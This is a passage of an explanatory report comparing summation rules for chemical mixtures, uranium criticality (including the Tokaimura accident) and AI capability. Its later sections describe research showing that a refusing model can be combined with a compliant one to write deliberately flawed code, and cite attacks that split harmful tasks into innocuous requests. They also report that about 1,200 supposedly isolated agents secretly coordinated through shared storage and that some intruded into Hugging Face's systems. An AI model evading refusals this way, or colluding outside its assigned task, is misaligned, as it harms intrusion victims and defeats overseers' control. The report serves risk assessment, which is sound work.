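The largest discrepancy was in a mixture of five parabens, a group of preservatives, which had its effect at a hundredth of the predicted concentration. The cause is unclear, and other studies of mixtures with parabens in similar tests found no such discrepancy. In another study, four chemicals given to rats had a stronger effect than predicted on malformations of the penis, but were additive for other signs of disrupted development in the same animals. So a mixture can be additive for one harm and synergistic for another, which is another reason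 to keep separate sums for different hazards, as the Seveso directive does.

These results suggest roughly how much margin a summation rule needs. If a mixture is twice as strong as predicted, it reaches the chosen effect when its fractions add up to 0.5. If it is ten times as strong, a sum of 0.1 is enough. A regulator could allow for most interactions by lowering the limit from 1 to 0.5, but would need a special rule for the few much stronger ones.

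Not adding the fractions can cause a larger error than adding them. Ten chemicals at 0.9 each add up to 9. If that sum were off by a factor of two in either direction, the right answer would be between 4.5 and 18, far above the 0.9 from checking each chemical alone. But more than 80% of the mixtures that Martin and colleagues rechecked had only two or three ingredients, so the evidence for mixtures of ten is thinner. The evidence also concerns doses that reach a living thing, whereas the tonnage thresholds for chemical sites also depend on how an accident might unfold, so these experiments support the Seveso health sum only indirectly.

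### The EU's proposed mixture factor

Under REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, assessors mostly evaluate one substance at a time. They divide the expected exposure by the level considered safe, and the result, called the risk quotient, must not exceed 1. Several chemicals with risk quotients just below 1 could therefore all pass, even if the same fish were exposed to all of them.

A Seveso operator can list everything on its site, but a company that makes one chemical cannot know which others will be in a river downstream. In 2020 the European Commission therefore proposed a mixture assessment factor (MAF), which would reserve part of the safe total for other chemicals. With a factor of 5, no substance could have a quotient above 1/5. This would effectively lower every threshold in advance, which is a poor method for a storeroom but easier to justify when nobody can list all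 the chemicals present.

Backhaus and colleagues compare the safe total to a cup that all the chemicals fill together, an idea they take from American pesticide regulation. For a mixture of n chemicals, a factor of n guarantees a total of no more than 1, assuming additivity. Real mixtures usually need a smaller factor because many of the chemicals take up little of the cup. *Chemical Mixtures in the EU Population* also finds that a factor of n is too strict for most real mixtures. Values under discussion range from 5 to 100, and Backhaus and colleagues suggest starting with 5 and revising it as data improve.

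Supporters of a mixture assessment factor (MAF) argue that people and wildlife are already exposed to mixtures above the safe total. They cite a study of declining sperm quality that found combined exposures 5 to 100 times the acceptable total. They also argue that existing safety margins barely cover the uncertainty about individual chemicals and leave nothing for mixtures. In June 2025, Rudén (2025) made this case to the European Commission and EU environment ministers on behalf of 250 scientists in *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor (MAF) in REACH*.

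Cefic, the European chemical industry association, objects to applying a mixture assessment factor (MAF) to all chemicals. In *Action 6 Avoid integrating MAF in REACH* (2025), it warns that makers of products such as paints, adhesives and fertilisers might have to change their recipes or carry out their own safety assessments. In *Mixture Assessment Factor*, it favours targeting the relatively few chemicals that seem to account for most of the combined risk.

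Two cases support part of this objection by showing that a single factor can be too strict in one river and too weak in another. If a river contains three chemicals with quotients of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, their total of 0.9 is acceptable, but a factor of 5 would still force the first chemical down to 0.2. In another river, ten chemicals at 0.2 each would all comply, although their total is 2.

Targeting the worst chemicals would avoid some unnecessary restrictions, but regulators would have to know which chemicals those are, and they can differ from river to river. Backhaus and colleagues note that known substances may explain less than a tenth of the toxic effects measured in environmental and human samples.

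Critics also object that the factor would restrict chemicals that contribute almost nothing. PARC, a European research partnership on chemical risks, reports wide agreement that this makes one version of the factor unsuitable. The version that Backhaus and colleagues describe caps each chemical's quotient, so it would not affect a chemical at 0.05 but would affect one at 0.3, even where hardly any other chemicals were present.

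Some toxicologists doubt that people need the extra protection. *Basic concepts of mixture toxicity and relevance for risk evaluation and regulation* argues that adequate control of individual substances can reliably prevent harm from additive mixtures. That could be right if people's actual exposures are far below the limits, since even many small fractions may not add up to 1. But the commentary also says that reliable data on human exposure are missing, so this is hard to check.

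The proposal has stalled. An EU review body rejected the Commission's draft revision of REACH in September 2025. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not issue the revision. She said industry needed legal certainty and this was the wrong time to reopen the law.

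The Commission can still amend the annexes to REACH without the Parliament, so the mixture assessment factor could return that way. On 19 August 2026, the European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) publicised the scientists' case but said that no major changes to REACH were expected soon. As of 1 September, EU law did not require the factor, and Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) described it as unclear whether the Commission's interest would lead to an amendment.

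### Why safe amounts of uranium can react together

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Whether this becomes a chain reaction depends on how many neutrons escape or get absorbed first. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out and the material is subcritical. If k is 1, the reaction keeps going and the material is critical, and if k is above 1, the reaction grows.

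A small lump of uranium is subcritical because most neutrons escape through its surface. If another lump is nearby, some of the escaping neutrons enter it and cause fissions, and some of its neutrons enter the first lump. Two lumps that are each subcritical alone can therefore sustain a reaction together, even without touching.

A simplified model shows how much this depends on spacing. Suppose that each fission in a lump causes an average of 0.8 new fissions in the same lump and 0.05 in each of the other lumps. For a group of n identical lumps, all equally close to each other,

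k = 0.8 + 0.05 × (n − 1)

Four lumps give k = 0.95, which is subcritical, and a fifth brings k to 1. If the lumps are further apart, so that each fission causes only 0.01 new fissions in each of the others, it takes 21 lumps to reach 1. The lumps are the same in both cases, so any rule that gave each lump a fixed fraction would be wrong for at least one spacing.

Neutron loss also depends on shape. A sphere loses the fewest neutrons because it has the smallest surface for its volume, while a thin sheet or a narrow cylinder loses many more. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235, and reflects some of the escaping ones back. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 metal needs a mass of roughly 50 kilograms to become critical, but less than one kilogram can be enough when the uranium is dissolved in water and surrounded by more water.

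The IAEA's A/D ratio does not measure whether uranium will start a chain reaction, and the mass of uranium is not enough to predict it either. Three bare 20-kilogram lumps each have 0.4 of the critical mass for metal, so their fractions add up to 1.2. They would start a chain reaction if pressed together into a ball, but not if kept in three distant buildings. A single lump dissolved in a large tank of water could become critical by itself, although its fraction was only 0.4.

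### The criticality safety index

Companies have to put several packages of fissile material on one lorry, and the driver cannot calculate the neutron multiplication factor (k). The IAEA's transport regulations therefore assign each package a criticality safety index (CSI). The loader adds up the indexes and compares the total with a limit.

The package designer does the difficult work beforehand. Tests that include a nine-metre drop and a 30-minute fire at 800°C show how a severe accident could damage the package. The designer then has to demonstrate, usually with computer calculations, how many identical packages can be stacked together without becoming critical. This covers two situations:

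- 5N undamaged packages, with nothing between them
- 2N damaged packages, with whatever amount of water between them would be most dangerous.

In both cases, the designer assumes that water surrounds the whole stack and reflects neutrons back into it. N is the largest number for which both stacks stay subcritical, and the index is

CSI = 50/N

Suppose up to 80 undamaged packages would be subcritical, but only up to 20 damaged ones. The first limit allows N to be at most 80/5 = 16, and the second allows at most 20/2 = 10. The designer has to use the smaller number, so N = 10 and each package has an index of 50/10 = 5.

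The total on an ordinary vehicle must not exceed 50, which allows ten of these packages. The margin is good, because 50 undamaged packages, or 20 badly damaged ones, would still be subcritical. Even if two fully loaded lorries collided and all their packages ended up in one heap, there would be only 20. The limit rises to 100 if a single sender has exclusive use of the vehicle and controls the loading. That vehicle could carry 20 packages, the number the designer has shown to be safe after an accident.

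The index is a sum of fractions in another form. Each package uses up 1/N of the vehicle's ordinary limit, and multiplying by 50 just gives more convenient numbers. N comes from an analysis of many packages together, so it already accounts for their interaction, whereas a regulator can choose a Seveso threshold by considering one chemical alone.

The method also lets a loader combine different designs. Six packages with N = 10, each with an index of 5, contribute 30, and ten packages with N = 25, each with an index of 2, contribute 20, for a total of 50. The designer of each package analyses only stacks of that package, and a mixture of two designs could behave differently from either. The method therefore assumes that the margins in 5N and 2N are large enough to cover the difference.

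The total also means little unless the rule defines which packages to count together. Two groups that each total 50 would total 100 if someone pushed them together. For packages stored during a journey, the regulations therefore limit each group to 50 and require at least six metres between groups. The NRC's single-barrier test sets its boundary by what a thief could reach, whereas the distance here has to limit how many neutrons pass between groups.

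### The Tokaimura accident

On 30 September 1999, workers at JCO's fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, caused a chain reaction by combining batches of uranium that were each within the plant's limit. The uranium was for an experimental reactor and contained 18.8% uranium-235, several times the proportion in ordinary power-station fuel. The limit for uranium of this kind was 2.4 kilograms per batch.

The approved process also relied on the shape of the equipment. Workers were supposed to pass the dissolved uranium through a tall, narrow column, from which many neutrons would escape. To save time, they dissolved the uranium in steel buckets and poured the solution through a funnel into a precipitation tank. This tank was much wider than the column and had a jacket of cooling water around it. It was safe for one batch, but its shape gave little protection if someone added more.

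The workers poured in four batches on 29 September and continued the next morning. At about 10:35, while they were adding the seventh batch, the solution became critical. The tank held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, or

16.6/2.4 ≈ 6.9

times the batch limit. Two of the three workers nearby received fatal doses of radiation and died within seven months. The authorities evacuated people living within 350 metres and told about 310,000 people within 10 kilometres to stay indoors.

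Even a crude sum would have indicated danger, since it passed 1 as soon as the workers began to add a second batch. But it would not have shown when the reaction would start. The seventh batch set it off, after six batches with a total of about 6 had not. The same uranium would have been much less likely to react in the narrow column.

The reaction continued for about 20 hours. Workers stopped it by draining the water from the cooling jacket, which let more neutrons escape from the tank. They then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to keep the reaction from restarting. All the uranium was still in the tank when the reaction stopped.

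## AI models used in combination

Developers usually test models for potential misuse one at a time, but someone who wants to do harm can use several together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that comply. One such pair succeeded on 43% of a set of harmful programming tasks, while neither model alone succeeded on more than about 3%.

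### The vulnerable-code test

The researchers wanted to know whether someone could get models to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Such a person might contribute the program to shared software and exploit the flaw later. The general approach is to divide the task so each model gets a part it can do and does not refuse.

The capable models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in rising order of ability. They almost always refused the harmful requests. The weaker models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral AI, all of which anyone could download. Most of the weaker models nearly always answered but often wrote poor code.

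The test had 300 examples, made from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. The researchers compared every pair of models with two single-model baselines. In the first, one model received the whole task in a single request. In the second, one model did all the parts of the divided task, which showed whether a gain came from the second model or from dividing the work. A program counted as a success only if OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not one of the tested models, judged that it worked and contained the flaw.

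| Model | Alone, one request | Alone, divided task | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% (with itself) |

Mistral 7B doubled its success rate with Opus, while Mixtral's rose only from 25% to 31%. Each of these figures has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so Mixtral's gain could be due to chance. Dividing the task had also lowered Mixtral's score to 16% when it worked alone, so much of the help from Opus only made up for that loss. Pairs of Claude models hardly improved.

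### Complementary abilities

A model needs both skill and compliance to produce a harmful program. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model writes a good program 90% of the time but refuses every harmful request, and another always complies but writes a good program only 3% of the time. Alone, the first succeeds 0% of the time and the second 3%. If the second model can do the harmful part for half of the first model's good programs, together they succeed 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. Combining two models that both refuse doesn't help, however skilled they are, which is consistent with the results for pairs of Claude models.

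Mistral 7B and Mixtral scored almost the same alone, but when each worked with the same partner, one pair reached 50% and the other 31%. No one could have predicted this difference from the separate scores alone. A weaker partner can also add more danger than a stronger one. In another test by Jones and colleagues, on writing hacking programs, Claude 3 Haiku reached 18% with Mixtral and 13% with the more capable Opus.

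These models interact, in the sense used for chemicals. Independent action, which treats each model as a separate chance of success, predicts success rates of 3% for Opus with Llama 2 70B, 24% with Mistral 7B and 25% with Mixtral. The measured rates were about 13, 2 and 1.2 times as high, respectively. A regulator could not correct for this by lowering the limit from 1 to 0.5, because the size of the interaction varies so much between pairs.

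Llama 2 7B and Opus each scored 0 alone but reached 10% together, which no weighting of their individual scores can produce. Toxicologists could predict the joint effect of eight chemicals, each at a dose with no detectable effect, because they knew how much of each chemical would have an effect alone. A model that always refuses has no equivalent dose, because repeating the request only produces more refusals.

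### How far the results apply today

Using GPT-4 as a judge is a weakness, because it may have accepted programs that would not work or flaws that nobody could exploit. Jones and colleagues chose it because experts would otherwise have had to label 12,000 outputs, and even some of the researchers struggled to assess the programs without AI help. A modest error rate would probably not turn 3% into 43%, but it could easily matter for the Mixtral result.

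The tasks were also synthetic. Claude 3 Opus helped to write the questions, which were at the level of an advanced programming class and each needed only one short program. Attacking a real organisation takes many more steps. The researchers did not try very hard to get around the Claude models' refusals directly, so using a second model may not have been the easiest route to misuse. In the version published at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, Jones and colleagues still conclude that testing models individually is inadequate. This conclusion requires only that some pairs of models do much better than either model alone.

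All the models in the experiment are now old, but later tests indicate that capable models can still contribute to harmful tasks that someone spreads over many innocuous requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) included GPT-5 in its tests, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.2.

The weaker models in these combinations have improved too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best downloadable models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that safeguards on downloadable models are much easier to remove. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the ability of both models, so today's pairs could be more dangerous than those of 2024. But a downloadable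 model that can do nearly everything a proprietary one can gains less from being combined with it, so the extra danger from combining them may shrink even as the total danger grows.

People who misuse AI already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a covert influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes the typical pattern as planning with ChatGPT and carrying out the plan with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again reported that such groups may use different models at different stages.

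These cases show that one company may see only part of an operation, like a vendor of radioactive sources that knows only about its own sale. In one case, OpenAI confirmed that a group it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had flagged. The cases do not establish that the combinations worked better than one model would have, since people may just choose a video model when they want a video.

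### Why a group can outperform its best member

On ordinary work no model has to refuse anything, so a group can gain only from differences in ability or from having more attempts and more time. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give a simple economic model of the first kind of gain. Each worker, human or AI, has a score for coding and a score for writing, and a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores:

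competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

If competence is the harmonic mean of two skill scores, a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer with the scores reversed. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, which gives a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". A team of coders stays at 1.8 however large it is, and copies of one AI model have the same problem because they share the same gaps.

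The gain depends on the formula. Using the harmonic mean means assuming that the weaker skill limits the whole job, as when bad instructions make a good program useless. With an ordinary average, the coder would score 5 alone and gain nothing in competence from working with a writer. The example illustrates when complementary skills help but is not evidence that real tasks work this way.

Competence is separate from coordination, which determines how well a group copes with growth. If c is the members' average coordination score, output per worker is highest at a size of

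1.75/(1 − c) − 1

The coders and writers have c = 0.75, so their best team size is 6. With c = 0.9 it would be about 16, and once c exceeds 1, output per worker keeps rising as the group grows. The example also includes coordinators, who score only 1 on both skills but 0.97 on coordination. Adding one coordinator to a team of six raises total output from about 83 to 91. The coordinator would rank last in tests of individual workers, so summing individual scores would miss most of this contribution.

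Imas and colleagues think that teams of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, usually with tools) still coordinate badly. They cite a study in which such teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who credits coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Each team and single agent had the same tools and about the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, agents working under a coordinator had an average success rate of 63%, against 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

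Some of the tasks are easier for a team to divide than others. Several agents can read different financial documents at once. To craft an object in the game, however, one agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and finishes in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, then spent much of its budget on messages.

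Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained just over a third of the variation in results. Still, it suggests that adding agents helps most with tasks that are hard for one agent, which would include dangerous tasks just beyond a model's ability.

Some reported gains from combining models come only from using more computing power. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, found that single agents matched or beat groups of agents on questions that require several linked steps, when both could generate the same amount of reasoning. This is useful to someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but it is less reassuring for a safety test, because a group's added danger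 is real even if it comes only from using more computing power.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with a single agent without holding the budget equal. The task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code the agents could not read. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers then gave a strong lead agent cheaper, weaker helpers. When the helpers only explored the program and planned, the team got almost half the gain of an all-strong team for 14% of the extra cost. When the helpers wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong agent alone. The same weak model can therefore raise or lower a group's ability depending on its role, so it is hard to assign the model a fixed fraction of a threshold.

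### Groups of different models

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted.

| Benchmark | Best member alone | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
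| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the ideal team in the last column, which always picks a right answer if any member has one. Compared with their best single member, ordinary teams were clearly worse only in mathematics. The other differences are at most two points, too small to mean much with 100 questions. Teams did better than their best member on four benchmarks when the researchers told them which model had the most expertise on each question. In real use, nobody would usually know this in advance.

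The last column shows how much ability went unused. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly half the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but the team answered only 28% of all questions correctly. In separate experiments with survival puzzles, members often compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams fell further behind their expert.

Other ways of combining models also have limits. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) notes that sending a question to one chosen model can do no better than that model, while merging several answers can fail if weaker models make the same mistakes. In experiments on several benchmarks, *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that choosing models whose errors differ worked better than choosing them on individual quality alone. *Mixture of Complementary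 Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) likewise argues that individual performance is not enough to identify the best combination.

### Many copies of one model

Picking the right answer is much easier when a computer can check it. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 automatically scored tasks, including proving mathematical results, writing faster programs for graphics chips and exploiting a known browser flaw. All the agents in the main test were copies of one fairly small downloadable model, Qwen3.8-27B, and each worked for 12 hours. The study compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members could read and post notes on a shared forum, and kept only the best result in both cases.

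The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On a task of converting a difficult proof into a computer-checkable form, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. On the browser task, the best team scored 17% higher. So copies working together can outperform the best of the same number working separately, even though they share the same gaps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents sharing discoveries. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's improved solution within ten minutes.

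They explain the advantage of several small teams with a statistical model. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a_N

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and a_N is a number that grows slowly with N. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On a task called graph node classification, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model predicts

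best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7

best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

The formula predicts a gain of about 13%, and the measured gain was 17%. The number of agents is a poor measure of danger because, under the same formula, going from ten separate agents to a hundred raises the expected best score by only about one standard deviation.

The arrangement of the agents matters, as the spacing of uranium lumps does. One team of 100 agents scored lower than the best of ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, and on two of them it scored lower than the best of 100 separate agents. Large teams tended to settle on one solution. Replacing the forum with a manager who assigned the work also made teams perform worse on the three tasks tested, although coordinators had helped in Kim and colleagues' financial test. The evidence on large teams is thin, with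 only one to five runs for each size. The ten-agent teams had only ten or eleven runs per task, so each result for the best of ten teams rests on little more than one set of ten runs.

On the proof task, one agent using OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6-sol beat one Qwen team. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the researchers could run eight Qwen teams, whose best result was 52.0, against 47.9 for the GPT-5.6-sol agents. At equal cost, the Qwen teams won on four of the eight tasks with enough data to compare. A group of smaller models can therefore exceed a performance level that a regulator might associate only with a larger model, at least where a computer can check the results. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do.

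It may also be hard to know which agents are working together. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a breakdown in alignment, since the agents did not simply do their assigned tasks. Counting each agent separately would also have given about 1,200 items, even though many of the agents were acting as a group.

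## Tools and scaffolds added to an AI model

An AI model can gain abilities after training when people connect it to search engines, other programs and copies of itself. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such techniques and estimated that most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. A summation rule for AI would have to count these additions, but their effects often multiply or overlap instead of adding up.

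### One task with and without tools

Suppose someone asks a model how last year's rainfall in a town compared with the average of the previous thirty years. The model's training data ends before last year, so it can only guess. A search engine lets it find all 31 annual figures, and a program that runs code lets it calculate the average exactly. It can keep the figures in a notes file while it works. With more time to reason, it may notice that one year's figure is in inches. Several copies of the model can also work separately and submit the most common answer. Specialist flood software can use the figures to work out whether the town's drains would cope with another wet year.

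The model is the same throughout. To see how the gains combine, suppose that it needs both the right figures and the right arithmetic, with these invented success rates:

| Tools | Right figures | Right arithmetic | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Search | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Code | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Search and code | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The model answers correctly 5% of the time with no tools, 45% with search, 10% with code, and 90% with both. Search makes a right answer nine times as likely and code makes it twice as likely, and these effects multiply because each tool removes a different obstacle. Adding the separate gains of 40 and 5 percentage points to the original 5% would give only 50%.

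Suppose someone adds a second search engine instead of code. By itself, it would raise the chance of finding the right figures from 10% to 80%, an eightfold gain. Multiplying the gains from both search engines would give a success rate of 5% × 9 × 8 = 360%, which is impossible. The second engine adds little because the first has already found most of the figures.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a tool that adds ten points to a mathematics score with one that adds ten points to a programming score. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into training compute. They take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score with the addition. They then estimate C′, the compute that would produce the same score without the addition, and calculate

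compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

A gain of 5 means that the addition improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have, and a gain of 1 means no improvement.

One example is Toolformer, a fairly small language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 21 times as much (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP). The gain from the tools, measured as the equivalent increase in training compute, was therefore more than 20 on these tests. It was more than 7 on another set of questions, but only 1 on translation, where the model did not improve significantly even though it had a translation system.

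Sometimes no larger model gives a suitable comparison. Davidson and colleagues then assume that the score rises by a fixed number of points whenever training compute grows tenfold. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and they estimate that it had about ten times the training compute. A scaffold called LATS, which lets a model explore and evaluate many possible courses of action, scored 39 points more than a simpler scaffold. This gives

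10^(39/15) ≈ 400

They consider this figure very uncertain because it relies on only two models. The table shows some of their firmer estimates.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | 1 to more than 20 | About the same |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | About 1 to 43 | Up to 1.1 times |
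| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on several tests, less on others | Up to 10 times |
| LATS scaffold | More than 10 in programming | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 in mathematics | About 200 times |

Some of these additions need extra training, but this typically costs less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. The cheapest additions would cost less than 0.01% of that, or under $5,000, so many people who could not afford to train such a model could afford to improve one.

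The estimates probably exaggerate some gains. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' experiments, and those researchers may have chosen tests that made their techniques look good. Some of the larger models had also received too little training data for their size, so a smaller model with a tool could match them more easily. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller.

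A compute-equivalent gain is also narrower than a real increase in training compute. More training usually improves a model at many tasks, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A regulator therefore could not account for a good set of tools simply by multiplying the model's training compute by 20.

### Adding, multiplying and overlapping

Suppose that a regulator sets a threshold at the level of ability that a certain amount of training compute would produce. A model has a tenth of that compute, and two tools have gains of 5 and 4 on the dangerous task. With the first tool, the model reaches 0.5 of the threshold, an increase of 0.4. With the second, it reaches 0.4, an increase of 0.3. Three ways of combining them give

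adding the increases: 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8

multiplying independent gains: 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 2

complete overlap: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

If the gains from two tools are independent, the model is at twice the threshold while the sum is still below 1, so the rule is too weak. If the gains overlap completely, the sum is too high and the rule is too strict.

A regulator could instead add logarithms, since multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms. The model needs a tenfold gain to reach the threshold, so each tool's fraction is the share of that distance it covers:

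log 5/log 10 + log 4/log 10 ≈ 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30

This sum of fractions correctly exceeds 1 when the gains are independent, but it is too high when they overlap, so it would work best as a cautious first check. The fractions also depend on the model. For a model with a hundredth of the threshold compute, the same two tools cover only 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 of the distance to the threshold. Ten tonnes of chlorine count as the same fraction of a Seveso threshold at every site, but a search engine has no fixed fraction. Its gain may also change, because larger models often benefit more from additions than smaller ones.

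Davidson and colleagues suspect that additions for the same task have diminishing returns, so that their combined gain is much lower than the product of their separate gains. They could not test this properly because few studies measured techniques both separately and together.

Researchers trained Google's PaLM model further on scientific papers to produce Minerva, then had Minerva answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. On a test of university science courses, this voting raised the estimated gain from 67 to 2,400, a factor of about 36. On school mathematics problems, it raised the gain from 5 to 6, a factor of 1.2. The value of one addition to the same model can therefore differ thirtyfold between tests. Whether the gains from training and voting are independent can't be determined from these figures, because there is no estimate for voting without the extra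 training.

Some additions may not help at all. AlphaCode's developers made six changes to how they refined this programming model and selected its answers. A version with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) solved 6.7% of problems before the changes. As they were added one after another, its score became 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Together the changes nearly doubled the score, but three of them slightly lowered it when added, perhaps by chance. A rule that counted every addition as a positive fraction of the threshold would have included all six.

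More recent experiments also show gains and losses, but measure them in scores or costs rather than compute. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a coordinator helped agents with financial analysis but hurt them in Minecraft, so its compute-equivalent gain would be above 1 for the first task and below 1 for the second. A shared forum helped Wang and colleagues' teams without changing the model, the number of agents or their working time, so a rule that counted only models and hours would not capture its effect.

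### Chemistry and biology tools

Some tools give a model abilities that no amount of extra training would. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that combined several copies of GPT-4 with web search, equipment manuals, a program for running code and a laboratory robot that handles liquids. Given a one-line instruction, the system could look up information, plan an experiment, write the robot's code and detect some of its own errors. It made several chemicals, with people carrying out some of the steps.

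A model without a robot can describe an experiment but can't carry one out, even with a thousand times the training compute. The compute-equivalent gain from adding the robot is therefore undefined, and a threshold based on training compute would not reflect the change.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more recent case from biology. In August 2026, researchers used models that specialise in genomes to propose thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models, filtering software, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory work, so it does not show what a novice could do with the same software.

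Two studies suggest that AI models help non-experts more with planning laboratory work than with doing it. In one, people with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The other tested 153 people in a laboratory and found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a task with several stages. The second study used models from mid-2025, so today's models might help more.

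This difference is expected if success requires every step. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of planning an experiment correctly and a 1% chance of carrying it out. The chance of doing both is 0.2%, and a model that raises the chance of planning correctly to 80% raises the total only to 0.8%. For a skilled technician with the same 20% chance of planning correctly but a 50% chance of carrying out the plan, the same model would raise the total from 10% to 40%. A test of the model and its software therefore also needs to specify who is using them and with what equipment. CSIS recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states.

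### What developers test

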